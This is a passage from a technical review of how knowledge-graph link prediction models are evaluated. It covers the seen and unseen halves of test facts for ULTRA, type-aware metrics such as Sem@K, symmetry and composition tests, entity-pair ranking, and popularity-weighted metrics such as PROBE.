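| CoDEx-M, same relations | 46.6% | 44.2% | 22.0% | 43.6% |
| FB15k-237, new relations, first | 69.6% | 64.4% | 49.9% | 27.5% |
| FB15k-237, new relations, second | 64.5% | 59.6% | 35.8% | 33.3% |
| CoDEx-M, new relations, first | 45.7% | 44.3% | 28.3% | 47.7% |
| CoDEx-M, new relations, second | 91.3% | 87.5% | 60.6% | 26.5% |

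This weakens the conclusion that Shomer and colleagues drew from ULTRA's large lead. On three of the four graphs with new relations, even popularity ranking beat every model that had trained on the accompanying graph. Those models seem to have made poor use of frequencies in the target graph, so they are weak comparisons for ULTRA. ULTRA's lead over the baseline is much smaller, between one and five percentage points on six of the seven graphs. That lead could come from transferred knowledge or from a better way of adding up the same local clues.

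### Questions with half of the answer in view

A more detailed analysis in *Half a Link can Be Enough to Predict a Whole Link* (Gregucci, Theeb and colleagues, 2026) suggests where ULTRA's successes come from. It divides each test fact into a query half (the known entity and the relation) and an answer half (the relation and the correct answer). A half is "seen" if it also occurs in another fact in the target graph.

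If the Curie family graph were the target graph, its three test facts would fall into these cases:

- **Only the answer half seen:** (Frédéric, nationality, France). Other people are French, but the graph gives no nationality for Frédéric.
- **Only the query half seen:** (Marie Curie, nationality, Poland). Marie already has a nationality, but nobody else is Polish.
- **Neither half seen:** (Frédéric, married to, Irène). Frédéric is not yet the head of a marriage fact, and Irène is not yet the tail of one.

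If the graph listed another Polish person, both halves of the second fact would be seen. Asking a question from the other end swaps which half is the question and which is the answer. For "Who is Polish?", only the answer half is seen, because the graph already lists a nationality for Marie.

Gregucci and colleagues counted the cases in the 57 graphs that Galkin's group had used and measured ULTRA's MRR on the 51 suitable ones. To find out what pretraining contributes, they also tested a version of ULTRA whose two message-passing networks kept their random starting weights. They trained only the final scoring layer, which holds about 10% of the model's parameters. In the table, the random-weight averages in the first and last rows come from their scores for individual graphs.

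| Halves seen | Share of questions | ULTRA, random weights | ULTRA, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40.9% | 0.304 | 0.392 |
| Answer half only | 26.5% | 0.419 | 0.547 |
| Query half only | 25.5% | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Neither | 7.1% | 0.258 | 0.245 |

The scores differ widely, 0.547 against 0.133, even though the two rows contain mostly the same facts, queried from opposite ends. Even with random weights, ULTRA did over three times as well when only the answer half was seen. If a country already has a "nationality" link, it receives messages through the same relation the question asks about, and the scoring layer can learn to recognise this without learning anything about nationality in general.

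If the answer half was seen, the answer has occurred with the relation at least once, so these questions also favor ranking answers by popularity. But the answer's total number of links does not fully explain the effect. Among answers with 34 to 55 links, ULTRA scored 0.511 when only the answer half was seen and 0.133 when only the query half was. The gap also remained when Gregucci and colleagues compared relations that allow one answer with those that allow many.

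They suggest that a seen query half misleads the model, because the model favours answers that resemble the ones it already knows. In one graph, a known answer scored at least as high as the expected one on 92% of such questions. But the filter removes known answers before ranking, so they cannot lower the expected answer's rank themselves. The explanation holds only if wrong candidates also score higher because they resemble known answers, and the test did not measure this.

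Pretraining helped when the answer half was seen but made almost no difference when only the query half was seen. On fully unseen questions, the pretrained model did slightly worse than the random one. Transferred knowledge should be easiest to detect on these questions, because answer frequencies don't help there. The averages therefore provide little evidence that ULTRA had learned general rules from its three training graphs. NELL-995 is a large exception, but it is excluded from the average because it has no questions with both halves seen. On its fully unseen questions, pretraining raised the MRR from 0.051 to 0.526.

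The graph can contain direct evidence for a fact that is "fully unseen." Frédéric's marriage is fully unseen, but reversing the fact that Irène married him gives the answer. The distance between entities can also help. A model with random weights can reach an MRR of about 0.25, which is far above chance, so much of that score probably comes from clues like these.

Two successors to ULTRA, MOTIF and TRIX, describe the relations in more detail. MOTIF adds links that join three or more relations. TRIX records which entities connect two relations, and alternates between updating its vectors for relations and for entities. On fully unseen questions, MOTIF scored 0.267 and TRIX 0.268. Both are better than ULTRA's 0.245, but only about 0.01 above ULTRA with random weights. Averaged over all questions, ULTRA scored 0.358 and MOTIF 0.359, so the average hides MOTIF's advantage on fully unseen questions.

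The average also depends heavily on which graphs it includes. Both halves are seen in 98% of the questions for Hetionet but in none for Metafam, an artificial graph of family relationships. Gregucci and colleagues attribute these proportions to how each benchmark was split, not to a deliberate choice.

Metafam also provides one of the better signs that ULTRA can learn how relations behave. Its MRR on Metafam was only 0.344 after the usual pretraining, but rose to 0.999 after further training on a separate graph of other families. ULTRA is unlikely to have reached a near-perfect score on such questions from answer frequencies. However, family graphs contain many inverse facts, so ULTRA may have learned little more than to infer "child of" from "mother of". Gregucci and colleagues do not compare this result with a one-step predictor.

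### Whether the wording of relation names helps

*SEMMA* adds the wording of relation names to ULTRA's structural information. A large language model cleans up each relation's name and writes a short description, which a text model turns into a vector. SEMMA builds a second relation graph by linking relations with similar vectors, then combines what it computes from this graph and from ULTRA's relation graph.

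Over 54 graphs, the average MRR rose from 0.365 with ULTRA to 0.374 with SEMMA. About two thirds of this gain comes from Metafam alone, where SEMMA's MRR was 0.330 higher than ULTRA's. Metafam's relation names, such as "mother of", are unusually informative. Adding the text lowered the MRR by 0.088 on YAGO3-10 and by 0.056 on Hetionet.

The SEMMA paper also reports that 32 of the 54 graphs included test facts that appeared in the pretraining data. This leakage affects earlier results for ULTRA too. On the other 22 graphs, SEMMA scored 0.353 and ULTRA 0.347, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

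Relation names made a bigger difference in a harder test, in which the relation in the question was absent from the target graph's known facts. ULTRA cannot tell such missing relations apart, so it gives the same answers to every such question about the same entity. SEMMA can still compare the missing relation's name with the names of known relations. Its MRR was 0.180 on Metafam, compared with 0.098 for ULTRA, and 0.058 on another graph, compared with 0.025.

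These gains are evidence that relation names carry useful meaning, but the language models learned that meaning from text, so the gains do not show that a model can learn it from links. The same is true of more recent systems that rely even more on language models. For example, *Knowledge Reasoning Language Model* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system on 25 inductive datasets. That system also uses descriptions of the entities, so its language model may have learned some of the answers in training.

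## Direct tests of types, logical properties and composition

MRR depends only on where the expected answer ranks in the model's list. If a model answers "Marie Curie, born in, ?" with a list of cities, it has at least learned what sort of thing a birthplace is. A list that mixes cities with people and chemical elements suggests that it hasn't, even if Warsaw has the same rank in both lists. Several groups have therefore tested directly for types, logical properties and composition.

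### Answers of the right type

Hubert, Brun and colleagues (2023), in *Sem@K*, proposed a metric for this. Sem@K is the share of a model's top K answers whose type fits the relation, averaged over all questions. The types come from the graph's schema, which specifies, for example, that "born in" joins people to cities. Suppose two models give these top five answers for Marie Curie's birthplace:

| Place | Model A | Model B |
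|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | Pierre Curie |
| 2 | **Warsaw** | **Warsaw** |
| 3 | Kraków | radium |
| 4 | University of Paris | Poland |
| 5 | Lyon | Paris |

Both models rank Warsaw second, so each has a reciprocal rank of 0.5. Four of Model A's top five answers are cities, which gives a Sem@5 of 4/5 = 0.8. Only two of Model B's top five are cities, so its Sem@5 is 0.4.

For graphs without a schema, Hubert and colleagues count an answer as fitting if it already appears in the same position with the same relation in the graph. Another version of the metric gives partial credit for related classes. If the right answer is a film, a television show gets ½ because the two classes share a parent class, while a park gets 0.

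They tested nine models on seven graphs and gave the models no information about types. The table shows some results for FB15k-237 and for YAGO3-37K, a graph of general knowledge. CompGCN is a graph neural network that updates its relation vectors as well as its entity vectors.

| Family | Model | FB15k-237: MRR | Sem@10 | YAGO3-37K: MRR | Sem@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | TransE | 0.273 | 0.949 | 0.184 | 0.988 |
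| Multiplication | DistMult | 0.289 | 0.922 | 0.225 | 0.959 |
| Multiplication | ComplEx | 0.267 | 0.761 | 0.430 | 0.859 |
| Convolution | ConvE | 0.310 | 0.961 | 0.493 | 0.910 |
| Graph network | R-GCN | 0.238 | 0.953 | 0.115 | 0.993 |
| Graph network | CompGCN | 0.337 | 0.992 | 0.399 | 0.996 |

The two metrics often rank models differently. On YAGO3-37K, ConvE had the best MRR but a lower Sem@10 than TransE, while R-GCN had the worst MRR of all nine models and one of the highest Sem@10 scores. Translation models and graph networks generally predicted entities of the correct type more often than multiplicative models did. CompGCN had the highest Sem@10 on five of the seven graphs and came within 0.01 of the highest on the other two.

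A model with a low Sem@10 can still usually rank the correct answer first. On YAGO4-19K, a smaller graph, ComplEx did so 88% of the time, yet fewer than half of its top ten answers had the right type. It evidently learned many individual answers without scoring other entities of the same type highly, which MRR does not penalise. Type errors in first place matter more, and on YAGO3-37K, ComplEx's first answer had the wrong type 26% of the time.

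Sem@K can also fall during training while MRR rises. On FB15k-237, this happened with DistMult and ComplEx, whose Sem@K peaked after a few passes through the data, while TransE's Sem@K stayed stable. Hubert and colleagues suggest that TransE's geometry gathers entities of the same class in one region, so the correct answer's neighbours mostly have the right type. They did not try to maximise each model's MRR, so differences between the model families may partly reflect the training settings.

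The main weakness of Sem@K is that a model would score extremely well if it simply ranked entities by how often they have been answers to a relation, because nearly all of those past answers have the right type. A high Sem@K is therefore no evidence that a model does more than count. R-GCN's high Sem@10 and low MRR are what one would expect from a predictor that relied heavily on counting. A low Sem@K is more informative, because it shows that the model made mistakes counting would have avoided.

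Even a perfect Sem@K score would cover only one part of a relation's meaning. Hubert and colleagues give the example of a schema in which people live in cities and presidents live in capitals. "Barack Obama lives in Seattle" breaks the rule about presidents, but Sem@K counts it as valid because Seattle is a city.

In *Behavioral Testing of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, Ben Rim, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) borrowed a method from software engineering, in which testers give a program inputs designed to check one capability at a time. To test for types on FB15k-237, they recorded the rank of the first entity with the same type as the expected answer, so if the answer was an actor, any actor counted. All five models had an MRR of at least 0.6 for both broad and narrow types, and the researchers concluded that the models were good at predicting types.

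That conclusion needs a baseline. About 34% of the entities in FB15k-237 are people. If the expected type is simply "person", a random ranking usually reaches a person within the first few places, and its average reciprocal rank is

(0.34 / 0.66) × ln(1 / 0.34) = 0.56.

On such questions, a score of 0.6 would be barely better than chance, though it would be much better than chance for narrower types, such as actors. The models still lost some accuracy to answers of the wrong type. Limiting the candidates to a relation's most common type raised DistMult's MRR by about 0.05 on questions about the broadest types.

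### Recovering classes from entity vectors

If a model has learned what kind of thing each entity is, it should be possible to read an entity's class from its vector. Jain, Kalo and colleagues (2021), in *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?*, tested this on YAGO3-10 and FB15k-237. (They are not the Jain and colleagues who compared popularity ranking with DistMult.) They arranged the classes in three levels:

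| Level | Example of the classes to tell apart |
|---|---|
| 1 | people, organizations, bodies of water, products |
| 2 | among people: artists, politicians, scientists, officeholders, writers |
| 3 | among scientists: physicists, chemists, biologists and seven other groups |

They took vectors from TransE, RESCAL, ComplEx, DistMult, ConvE and RDF2vec, which learns from random walks through the graph. For each set of classes, they trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the entities and tested them on the rest. They scored the classifiers by F1, which falls both when a classifier assigns wrong labels and when it misses correct ones.

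All the classifiers did very well at level 1 and got steadily worse at the lower levels. On YAGO3-10, F1 fell below 20% for the different kinds of scientist, and no model stood out. Jain, Kalo and colleagues also used clustering, which groups the vectors without using labels. It did worse than classification, even though they gave the clustering programs the number of classes.

They then compared the embeddings with SDType, a method from 2013 that uses no vectors. For each relation an entity has, SDType looks up how often entities with that relation belong to each class, then averages the results. SDType was competitive with the embeddings, especially at level 3.

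Jain, Kalo and colleagues attribute the failures to relations that several classes share. A person and a lake appear in different kinds of facts, but a physicist and a chemist both have a birthplace, a citizenship and perhaps an employer. At level 3, hardly any relation in YAGO3-10 belonged to only one class. Scores were generally better on FB15k-237, which has 237 relations, compared with 37 in YAGO3-10.

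This explanation makes the result weaker evidence against the embeddings. If the graph barely distinguishes physicists from chemists, we can't expect a model trained on it to do so. The comparison with SDType still shows that the embeddings added little to a count of relations, even though they could also have used the particular entities at the other end of each link, such as a physics institute.

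The high Sem@K scores are compatible with these low F1 scores. A model needs only a broad distinction to rank cities above people, and all the embeddings had learned distinctions this broad. Link prediction seldom requires finer ones, such as between physicists and chemists.

### Classes defined by facts

A class can also be defined by facts about its members, as in "people who play for a basketball team". Portisch and Paulheim (2022), in *The DLCC Node Classification Benchmark for Analyzing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested twelve forms of definition. Each test contains equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gets 50% right. They trained six classifiers on the entity vectors for each test and reported the best result.

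They ran the tests on DBpedia, a large graph drawn from Wikipedia, and on a synthetic graph with randomly generated facts. The table gives the accuracy for four of the definitions.

| Members have | Example | TransE: DBpedia | synthetic | ComplEx: DBpedia | synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a certain relation | has a child | 94.7% | 75.2% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| that relation to a certain entity | born in New York City | 98.5% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 100% |
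| that relation to a certain type of entity | plays for a basketball team | 98.7% | 61.5% | 96.6% | 51.8% |
| that relation at least twice | has won two awards | 93.8% | 54.3% | 88.3% | 54.5% |

On DBpedia, the vectors seem to contain nearly everything. On the synthetic graph, both models did very well when the definition named a particular entity, but performed close to chance when it involved a type or a number.

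Portisch and Paulheim explain the difference with the basketball example. In DBpedia, 95.6% of the people who play for a basketball team have a recorded playing position, compared with 13.6% of the people in the ordinary comparison group. A classifier that checked only for a playing position would be right about 95.6% of the members and 86.4% of the others, an accuracy of 91%, without using any information about what kind of team anyone played for. The synthetic graph has few correlations like this.

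The problem also affects other tests that train a classifier on vectors from a real graph. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain something correlated with the class, which may not be the property the researchers meant to test. One remedy is to choose non-members that are harder to distinguish from members. TransE's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.8% when the tasks were to separate people with several awards from people with exactly one, and to make similar distinctions in other subject areas.

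The poor results on the synthetic graph have other possible explanations. The classifiers had 1,000 examples there, compared with 5,000 on DBpedia, and the vectors had half as many dimensions. The synthetic graph also has 760 classes for 10,000 entities, or about 13 entities per class, which gives a model little chance to learn what the members of a class have in common. A classifier's failure shows only that it could not extract the information with the examples it had, and the vectors may still contain it.

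*Schema First! Learn Versatile Knowledge Graph Embeddings by Capturing Semantics with MASCHInE* (2023) provides some evidence that the classifiers did poorly because the vectors lacked the information they needed. Its method trains a model on a small graph derived from the schema before training it on the facts. On the synthetic tests, this raised F1 by more than ten percentage points for some of the definitions that ordinary embeddings handled badly, including the one in the basketball example.

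### Symmetry

Ben Rim and colleagues also tested whether models treat symmetric relations as symmetric. They identified ten such relations in FB15k-237, including marriage, siblings and neighbouring places, and built four tests. The table illustrates the tests with the Curie family.

| Test | Training data include | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Marie married to Pierre | Marie, married to, ? |
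| One direction unseen | Irène married to Frédéric, but not the reverse | Frédéric, married to, ? |
| Both directions unseen | neither direction | Frédéric, married to, ? |
| One-way relations | Marie mother of Irène | Irène, mother of, ? (Marie should rank low) |

The order of the models changed from test to test. LineaRE, which rescales and shifts entity vectors, and HAKE, a model designed for hierarchies, had the best MRR on the standard test set. LineaRE was far ahead of HAKE on memorization and on reversing known facts, but HAKE did better when the models had seen neither direction of a fact. ComplEx, second to last on the standard test set, was the best of the six models on these unseen facts. RotatE memorized well but did not do well on unseen facts, although its formula can represent symmetry exactly.

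These results show how much an average can hide, but only one of the tests isolates symmetry. When neither direction of a marriage is in the training data, symmetry does not help a model find the spouse, so it has to use other clues, such as shared children. ComplEx's success in these cases is evidence that it predicts such facts well, but gives little evidence about whether it has learned that the relation is symmetric.

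A low score on reversed facts can come from poor memorization of the training facts. DistMult did worst overall even though it always gives a fact and its reverse the same score, so when it fails on a reversed question, it has failed to fit the training fact itself. A fairer measure would compare each model's score on reversed facts with its score on the originals.

DistMult also passed the test for one-way relations, as did all the other models. DistMult cannot represent direction, so passing this test is not evidence that a model has learned a relation's direction. It probably passed because of competition from other candidates. With Warsaw as the head of "born in", DistMult ranks the people born in Warsaw highly, but there are many of them, so the particular person in the test may still get a low rank.

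### Rules extracted from the vectors

Another approach is to look for rules in the vectors themselves and use them to make predictions. Vecera (2024) did this in *Rule Mining on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* with ExpressivE, a model whose geometry can represent all the usual logical patterns.

ExpressivE represents a relation as a parallelogram in each dimension. A pair of entities is a point, with the head determining its position on one axis and the tail its position on the other. A triple fits if its point lies inside the parallelogram in every dimension. Swapping head and tail reflects the point across the diagonal, so a symmetric relation's parallelogram should be its own mirror image. If one relation implies another, its parallelogram should lie inside the other's.

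Training rarely produces exact matches, so Vecera scored how close each one came. For symmetry, he cut the parallelogram along the diagonal, folded one part onto the other and calculated

2 × area of overlap / total area of the two parts.

If two parts each have an area of 3 and overlap by 2.4, the score is 4.8/6 = 0.8. His algorithm turns good matches into rules that name an entity, such as "if X is related to this word sense, then this word sense is related to X", and keeps those that appear in at least half of the model's 32 dimensions.

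On WN18RR, the extracted rules scored 0.3226 on MRR, Hits@1, Hits@3 and Hits@10. The four scores are identical, so the rules either ranked the correct answer first or contributed practically nothing. AnyBURL's MRR on this benchmark is much higher, at 0.499.

Vecera describes the result as a set of symmetry rules, and the score fits that description. About 34% of the test facts in WN18RR have their reverse in the training data, so perfect rules for reversing known facts would score only slightly higher. The experiment is good evidence that the trained vectors encode symmetry in a form that people can read and use. It provides no comparable evidence that they encode composition or one relation implying another, although the geometry allows both.

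Rules that AnyBURL had not found scored 0.2773 on their own, which Vecera interprets as additional knowledge in the embedding. But each rule names a particular entity, so many of them may be special cases of the general symmetry rules that AnyBURL can also learn.

### Chains longer than those in training

Composition is easier to test when the answer requires more steps than any training example. In CLUTRR, a benchmark of family relationships, a model receives a chain of facts linking two people and has to name their relationship. For example, if Anna's father is Ben, Ben's sister is Clara and Clara's son is David, then David is Anna's cousin. Douglas and colleagues' synthetic triangles required only one such step.

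Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, trained models on chains of two to four facts and tested them on chains of five to ten. A model cannot pass by memorizing whole chains, since the test chains are longer than any it saw in training. It has to learn how two relations combine and apply this repeatedly. The table shows the share of correct answers.

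| Model | 5 facts | 7 facts | 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 97% | 60% | 45% |
| NBFNet | 83% | 58% | 53% |
| Edge Transformer | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| R5 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| EpiGNN | 99% | 99% | 98% |

R5 learns explicit rules for replacing two neighbouring relations with one. The Edge Transformer is a neural network whose structure suits this kind of replacement. EpiGNN is Khalid and Schockaert's own graph neural network. R-GCN and NBFNet, both designed for ordinary knowledge graphs, got about half of the longest chains wrong.

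One possible reason is that NBFNet combines relations in order from one end of the chain to the other, which can produce intermediate relationships that never appeared in training. Khalid and Schockaert give the example of a father's father's brother's daughter's brother's mother. Read in order, the chain passes through a great-uncle's daughter, which the model may have no way to represent. But the daughter's brother's mother is the great-uncle's wife, so the whole chain reduces to a great-aunt.

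EpiGNN works from both ends and combines the results. It also restricts what a vector can contain. Each entity's vector is a set of probabilities for its possible relationships to the person at the start of the chain, and the model learns a table of how relationships combine. If f and r are the probabilities for an entity and for the next relation, the result is

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ rⱼ aᵢⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the table's entry for relationship i followed by relationship j. Suppose Ben is Anna's father with probability 0.8 and her brother with probability 0.2, and the next fact says that Carl is Ben's father. A father's father is a grandfather and a brother's father is a father, so Carl is Anna's grandfather with probability 0.8 and her father with probability 0.2. If another path makes him her grandfather or her uncle, with probability 0.5 each, EpiGNN multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales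 them. Only "grandfather" survives. In practice, the table's relationships are abstract ones that the model learns for itself.

Khalid and Schockaert removed EpiGNN's features one at a time to see which mattered. With ten facts, accuracy fell from 99% to 82% when the model worked from one end only, and to 30% when its vectors no longer had to be probabilities. The order of combination therefore explains only a small part of EpiGNN's success. Most of it depends on a built-in assumption that every pair of people has one of a limited number of relationships, which suits family trees well.

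They also built harder tests from spatial and temporal logic, where a single path may leave several relations possible. One path might show that region A is either inside B or touching it, and another that A is either inside B or completely separate from it. Together, the paths show that A is inside B. R5, which depends on a single path, largely failed, while EpiGNN averaged 96% on the spatial version but fell to 80% on the hardest questions.

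Scores were considerably lower on Graphlog, a collection of artificial worlds with noisier rules. On the five hard worlds that Khalid and Schockaert used, EpiGNN's accuracy ranged from 61% to 91%, and R5 beat it on four of them. Near-perfect chaining on CLUTRR therefore does not guarantee reliable reasoning even on another artificial benchmark. Real graphs also have missing facts, errors and relations that often, but not always, occur together.

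Khalid and Schockaert then ran EpiGNN on the standard inductive versions of WN18RR and FB15k-237, ranking each correct answer against 50 sampled candidates. NBFNet had a higher Hits@10 than EpiGNN on six of the eight versions, with scores between 83% and 96%. The training and target graphs in these benchmarks require chains of similar length, so a model can rank answers very well without being able to generalize to longer chains.

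## Other ways to score the same models

Some shortcuts work only because of how researchers compute the score. DistMult can ignore a relation's direction because the test questions rarely expose the mistake, and popularity ranking does well because common answers make up so much of the average. Researchers could in principle fix both problems by scoring the same models differently on the same data.

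### Questions that nobody asks

Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, argue that the usual protocol tests question answering, which is easier than completing a graph. Every test question comes from a true triple, so it always makes sense and has an answer. Someone filling the gaps in a graph has no such list of questions and must judge every possible triple, including absurd ones such as (Ulm, born in, Einstein). A model can score that triple highly without lowering its MRR, because no test question is about where Ulm was born.

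Wang and colleagues' main example is DistMult, which gives the same score to the fact that Herbert Simon was nominated for the Nobel Prize and the claim that the Nobel Prize was nominated for Herbert Simon. They point out that anyone using DistMult to extend the graph would have to add both triples or neither, and would be wrong either way. Many graphs need to keep such errors rare. YAGO, for instance, is about 95% accurate.

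The usual test similarly hides TransE's tendency to match every entity with itself on symmetric relations. Each list of candidates contains the entity in the question only once, so this tendency lowers the correct answer by at most one place.

### Ranking all pairs together

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed entity-pair ranking. For each relation, the model scores every possible pair of head and tail, about 210 million pairs on FB15k-237. The researchers remove the pairs in the training and validation sets and check how high the test facts rank.

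In the Curie family graph, "nationality" has 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs, and the filter removes the three known facts. Suppose DistMult has fitted those three and gives its next-highest scores to the two missing facts, that Frédéric was French and Marie was Polish. In the usual test, it then ranks the correct answer first for all four questions about them, for an MRR of 1. In the list of pairs, the claims that France has the nationality Marie, Pierre and Irène take the first three places, because they score the same as the known facts but the filter leaves them in. The two test facts come fourth and sixth at best, since each also ties with its own reversal. Average precision is the mean of the shares of true facts down to each of those places, which is (1/4 + 2/6) / 2 = 0.29.

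The table compares the usual Hits@10 with Hits@100 for pairs. The latter is the number of test facts in a relation's top 100 pairs, divided by the maximum possible. The two columns measure different tasks, so the order of the models matters more than the size of the drop between them.

| Model | WN18: usual | pairs | FB15k: usual | pairs | FB15k-237: usual | pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.937 | 0.097 | 0.845 | 0.104 | 0.432 | 0.042 |
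| TransE | 0.908 | 0.315 | 0.777 | 0.363 | 0.466 | 0.176 |
| RESCAL | 0.939 | 0.609 | 0.699 | 0.303 | 0.427 | 0.150 |
| ComplEx | 0.948 | 0.904 | 0.835 | 0.486 | 0.435 | 0.166 |
| RuleN | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.420 | 0.158 |

On WN18, the usual test barely separates the five systems, while their scores on the pair ranking range from 0.10 to 0.97. The results for individual relations fit the models' scoring formulas. For "derivationally related form", which is symmetric, all of DistMult's top 100 pairs were test facts. Its top 100 pairs for each of the four most common one-way relations included only one test fact in total. None of TransE's top 100 pairs for the symmetric relation were test facts. TransE's vector for that relation had a length of only 0.1, compared with an average of 1.4 for the other relations. The top of its list was probably filled with pairs of a word sense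 with itself, of which WN18 has 40,943.

RuleN, a rule learner from Mannheim, was far ahead on FB15k and slightly ahead of ComplEx on WN18. On FB15k-237, TransE and ComplEx did a little better than RuleN, but every system did badly.

Wang and colleagues tuned each model separately for the pair ranking and allowed training on false triples with both entities replaced, so the poor results are not simply due to reusing models tuned for another task. But the pair ranking, unlike the old test, requires scores to be comparable between questions. Adding 10 to every candidate's score for one person would leave that person's rankings unchanged but move all of that person's pairs up the common list. A model could fail the pair ranking for this reason and still have learned which way a relation runs.

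### Missing facts that look like errors

Like the usual test, the pair ranking counts true facts missing from the graph as mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this problem may be worse in their test because it ranks so many more pairs.

To see how much it mattered, they took the top 100 pairs for the five most common relations in WN18 and also counted a pair as true if it followed from symmetry or transitivity. TransE's total for hypernyms rose from 5 to 33, and RESCAL's for "derivationally related form" rose from 6 to 68, but DistMult's totals did not change. The objection is therefore serious for some models, but it doesn't explain DistMult's low scores. They ran no similar check on FB15k-237, and Freebase lacks so many facts that some of the low scores there may understate how well the models did.

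The usual protocol can also be badly wrong. Moon and colleagues used a ComplEx model trained on YAGO3-10 to rank candidates for places in Quebec, with the town of Rosemère as the expected answer. Rosemère came 146th. Removing the known answers moved it up to 9th. Seven of the eight places still above it are also in Quebec, so its proper rank was 2nd. The reciprocal rank was 0.11 but should have been 0.50.

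### Corrections for popularity

In 2020, Mohamed and colleagues proposed versions of MRR and Hits@K that weight test facts by the popularity of their entities and relations. According to Gul and Bhat's summary of that work in *When Metrics Disagree* (2026), embedding models did significantly worse on rare entities than their standard scores suggested.

*How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?*, from December 2025, introduced a more adjustable metric called PROBE. It has two settings. The first, α, is "predictive sharpness", or how steeply the credit falls as the correct answer moves down the list. With N candidates, an answer at rank r earns

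1 − (1 − r^−α) / (1 − N^−α),

which is 1 for first place and 0 for last. With α = 1 this is almost exactly the reciprocal rank. The second setting, β, is "popularity-bias robustness". If the correct answer appears in d training triples, the question has the weight

1 / (ε + d)^β,

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The final score is the weighted average. With β = 0 all questions count equally, and a larger β shifts the weight to rare answers.

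Moon and colleagues compare MRR with Hits@5 using two models, one that ranks the three correct answers 1, 2 and 50 and another that ranks them 2, 2 and 5. If there are 10,000 candidates and the correct answers appear in 900, 100 and 4 training triples, their weights with β = 0.5 are 1/30, 1/10 and 1/2, so the rarest answer carries 79% of the total weight.

| Setting | Ranks 1, 2, 50 | Ranks 2, 2, 5 |
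|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 (nearly the MRR) | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| α = 0.25, β = 0 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| α = 1, β = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Changing either setting reverses the order. But lowering α also gives more credit to a model that identifies only the answer's type. Suppose a model ranks all 250 languages above the other 9,750 entities and puts the correct language last among them. It scores 0.004 with α = 1, 0.17 with α = 0.25 and 0.98 with α = −1, the lowest α in the later experiments. A low α may suit a recommender system, but it makes a good score weaker evidence that the model has learned anything more specific than types.

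The June 2026 version by Moon and colleagues uses a different weight. It multiplies one factor for the answer's share of all entity appearances in the graph by another for how much of the answer's own data uses the relation in the question. If c of the answer's d triples use that relation, and the graph has T triples, the weight is

1 / (ε₁ + d/2T)^β × 1 / (ε₂ + c/d)^β.

Without the small constants, d cancels and the weight becomes (2T/c)^β. An entity with 1,000 facts then has the same weight as an entity with ten, if each has five facts that use the relation. This brings the correction much closer to the count used in popularity ranking, and to what Shomer and colleagues found to matter most for TuckER's accuracy. If the answer has never occurred with the relation, the weight depends heavily on ε₂.

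The new weights lower TuckER's score on FB15k-237 from 0.353 at β = 0 to 0.098 at β = 0.8. Shomer's group measured a similar MRR, 0.104, for TuckER on questions whose answers had never occurred with the relation, so such questions probably dominate the score at β = 0.8.

On FB15k-237, both versions of PROBE move pLogicNet ahead of TuckER as β rises. On WN18RR they disagree:

| Model | December 2025: β = 0 | β = 0.8 | June 2026: β = 0 | β = 0.8 |
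|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNLogic | 0.482 | 0.368 | 0.481 | 0.082 |
| pLogicNet | 0.474 | 0.354 | 0.496 | 0.135 |
| TuckER | 0.469 | 0.367 | 0.463 | 0.079 |
| RotatE | 0.464 | 0.375 | 0.464 | 0.120 |

In the December paper, pLogicNet fell from second place to last as rare answers gained weight, while RotatE rose from last to first. In the June paper, pLogicNet led at every setting. The new weights cannot explain all of the difference between the papers, because pLogicNet's score with β = 0 also differs by 0.022, which is more than the gap between first and last place in December. Some of the reported changes in order are therefore too small to be strong evidence about the models.

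Changing α can also reorder the models. HousE, an embedding model related to RotatE, came last of six on WN18RR with α = 1 and first with α = −1. It placed fewer correct answers in the top two ranks than RNNLogic, but many more between 3rd and 100th.

Moon and colleagues also tested how missing facts affect PROBE, using an artificial family tree in which every fact is known. They scored ten versions of RotatE and ComplEx on all the test facts and then on 75% of them. PROBE preserved the order of the models better than Hits@K or earlier variants of MRR. That makes it a steadier measure of ranking ability, though it doesn't show what that ability depends on.

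### Candidates of the right type

Hubert and colleagues' Sem@K gives models credit for answers of the right type, while a type-restricted ranking gives no credit for this. In *TRIAGE*, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) define one that ranks the correct answer only against entities that the graph's schema allows for the relation. They argue that a model should not earn credit for ranking the correct answer above candidates that the schema already rules out. *TRIAGE* is mainly about retrieving facts from graphs for language models, and its experiment does not test the metric on link prediction.

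The biomedical benchmark ogbl-biokg already uses this idea. It ranks each answer against 500 random entities of the same type, according to *TranSHER* (2022). Douglas and colleagues built harder candidate lists for Wikidata with a similar aim.

Removing candidates can only improve a rank or leave it unchanged, so type-restricted scores are higher than ordinary ones. The gain depends on how many type errors a model makes. Wang and colleagues measured this for the pair ranking by deleting pairs of the wrong type. On FB15k, DistMult's Hits@100 rose from 0.10 to 0.36 and ComplEx's from 0.49 to 0.70, while TransE's rose only from 0.36 to 0.42. About 90% of FB15k's relations join entities of different types, so the deletions removed most of DistMult's reversed triples. RuleN makes no such errors and stayed at 0.84, still well ahead. On FB15k-237, the embedding models ended up between 0.18 and 0.22,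 all above RuleN's 0.16, so type errors explain their whole deficit there but only part of it on FB15k.

Short candidate lists can produce high scores even for a model that guesses. In the Curie family graph, the only countries are France and Poland. For Marie Curie's nationality, the usual filter removes France, so Poland is the only candidate left and every model ranks it first. Random guessing earns an average reciprocal rank of 0.75 when a relation has two candidates, and about 0.02 when it has 250. A type-restricted MRR should therefore be compared with random guessing for each relation.

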